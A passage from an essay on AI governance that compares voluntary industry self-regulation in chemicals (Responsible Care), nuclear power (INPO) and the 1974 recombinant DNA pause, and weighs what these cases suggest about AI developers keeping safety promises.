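Responsible Care fits his view best. Canadian chemical companies started the programme in 1985, a few months after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with their neighbours, but for years no outsider checked that they did.

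Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of the programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. A company could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving other members to cut pollution.

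But the same two economists studied accidents and estimated that membership cut them by more than two-thirds. The same promise covered both pollution and accidents, and there were no sanctions for breaking it. The results probably differed partly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so members already wanted to avoid accidents and the programme helped them do it. AI developers may similarly be more faithful to promises about models that could attack their own networks than to promises about slower harms to other people.

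American nuclear operators did better. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade every plant, and the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that they accepted this because another bad accident anywhere might have closed the whole industry. By the industry's figures, annual unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

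INPO was never purely voluntary in practice. The operators' insurer took its findings into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained about management for years with little effect. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. The commission was also tightening its own rules in those years, so the improvement was not entirely due to INPO.

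Most of the operators sold electricity in regions where they had no competition, so they were not rivals in the way AI developers are. Later evidence makes this difference look a little less important. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at the plants affected. But a nuclear plant that shuts down for repairs loses a few weeks' sales, without the risk of losing the entire market to whoever invents the next reactor.

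The pause in recombinant DNA research is the closest of the three to what AI developers are discussing. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, such as those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976.

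Paul Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. He had organised the pause himself and nobody had inspected the laboratories, but no serious breach has come to light in fifty years. The pause was narrow and lasted about seven months. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and no one was yet selling products made with the technique.

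By 1977 teams in California and Massachusetts were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. They destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with approved DNA. The public heard about it only months later, from a journalist.
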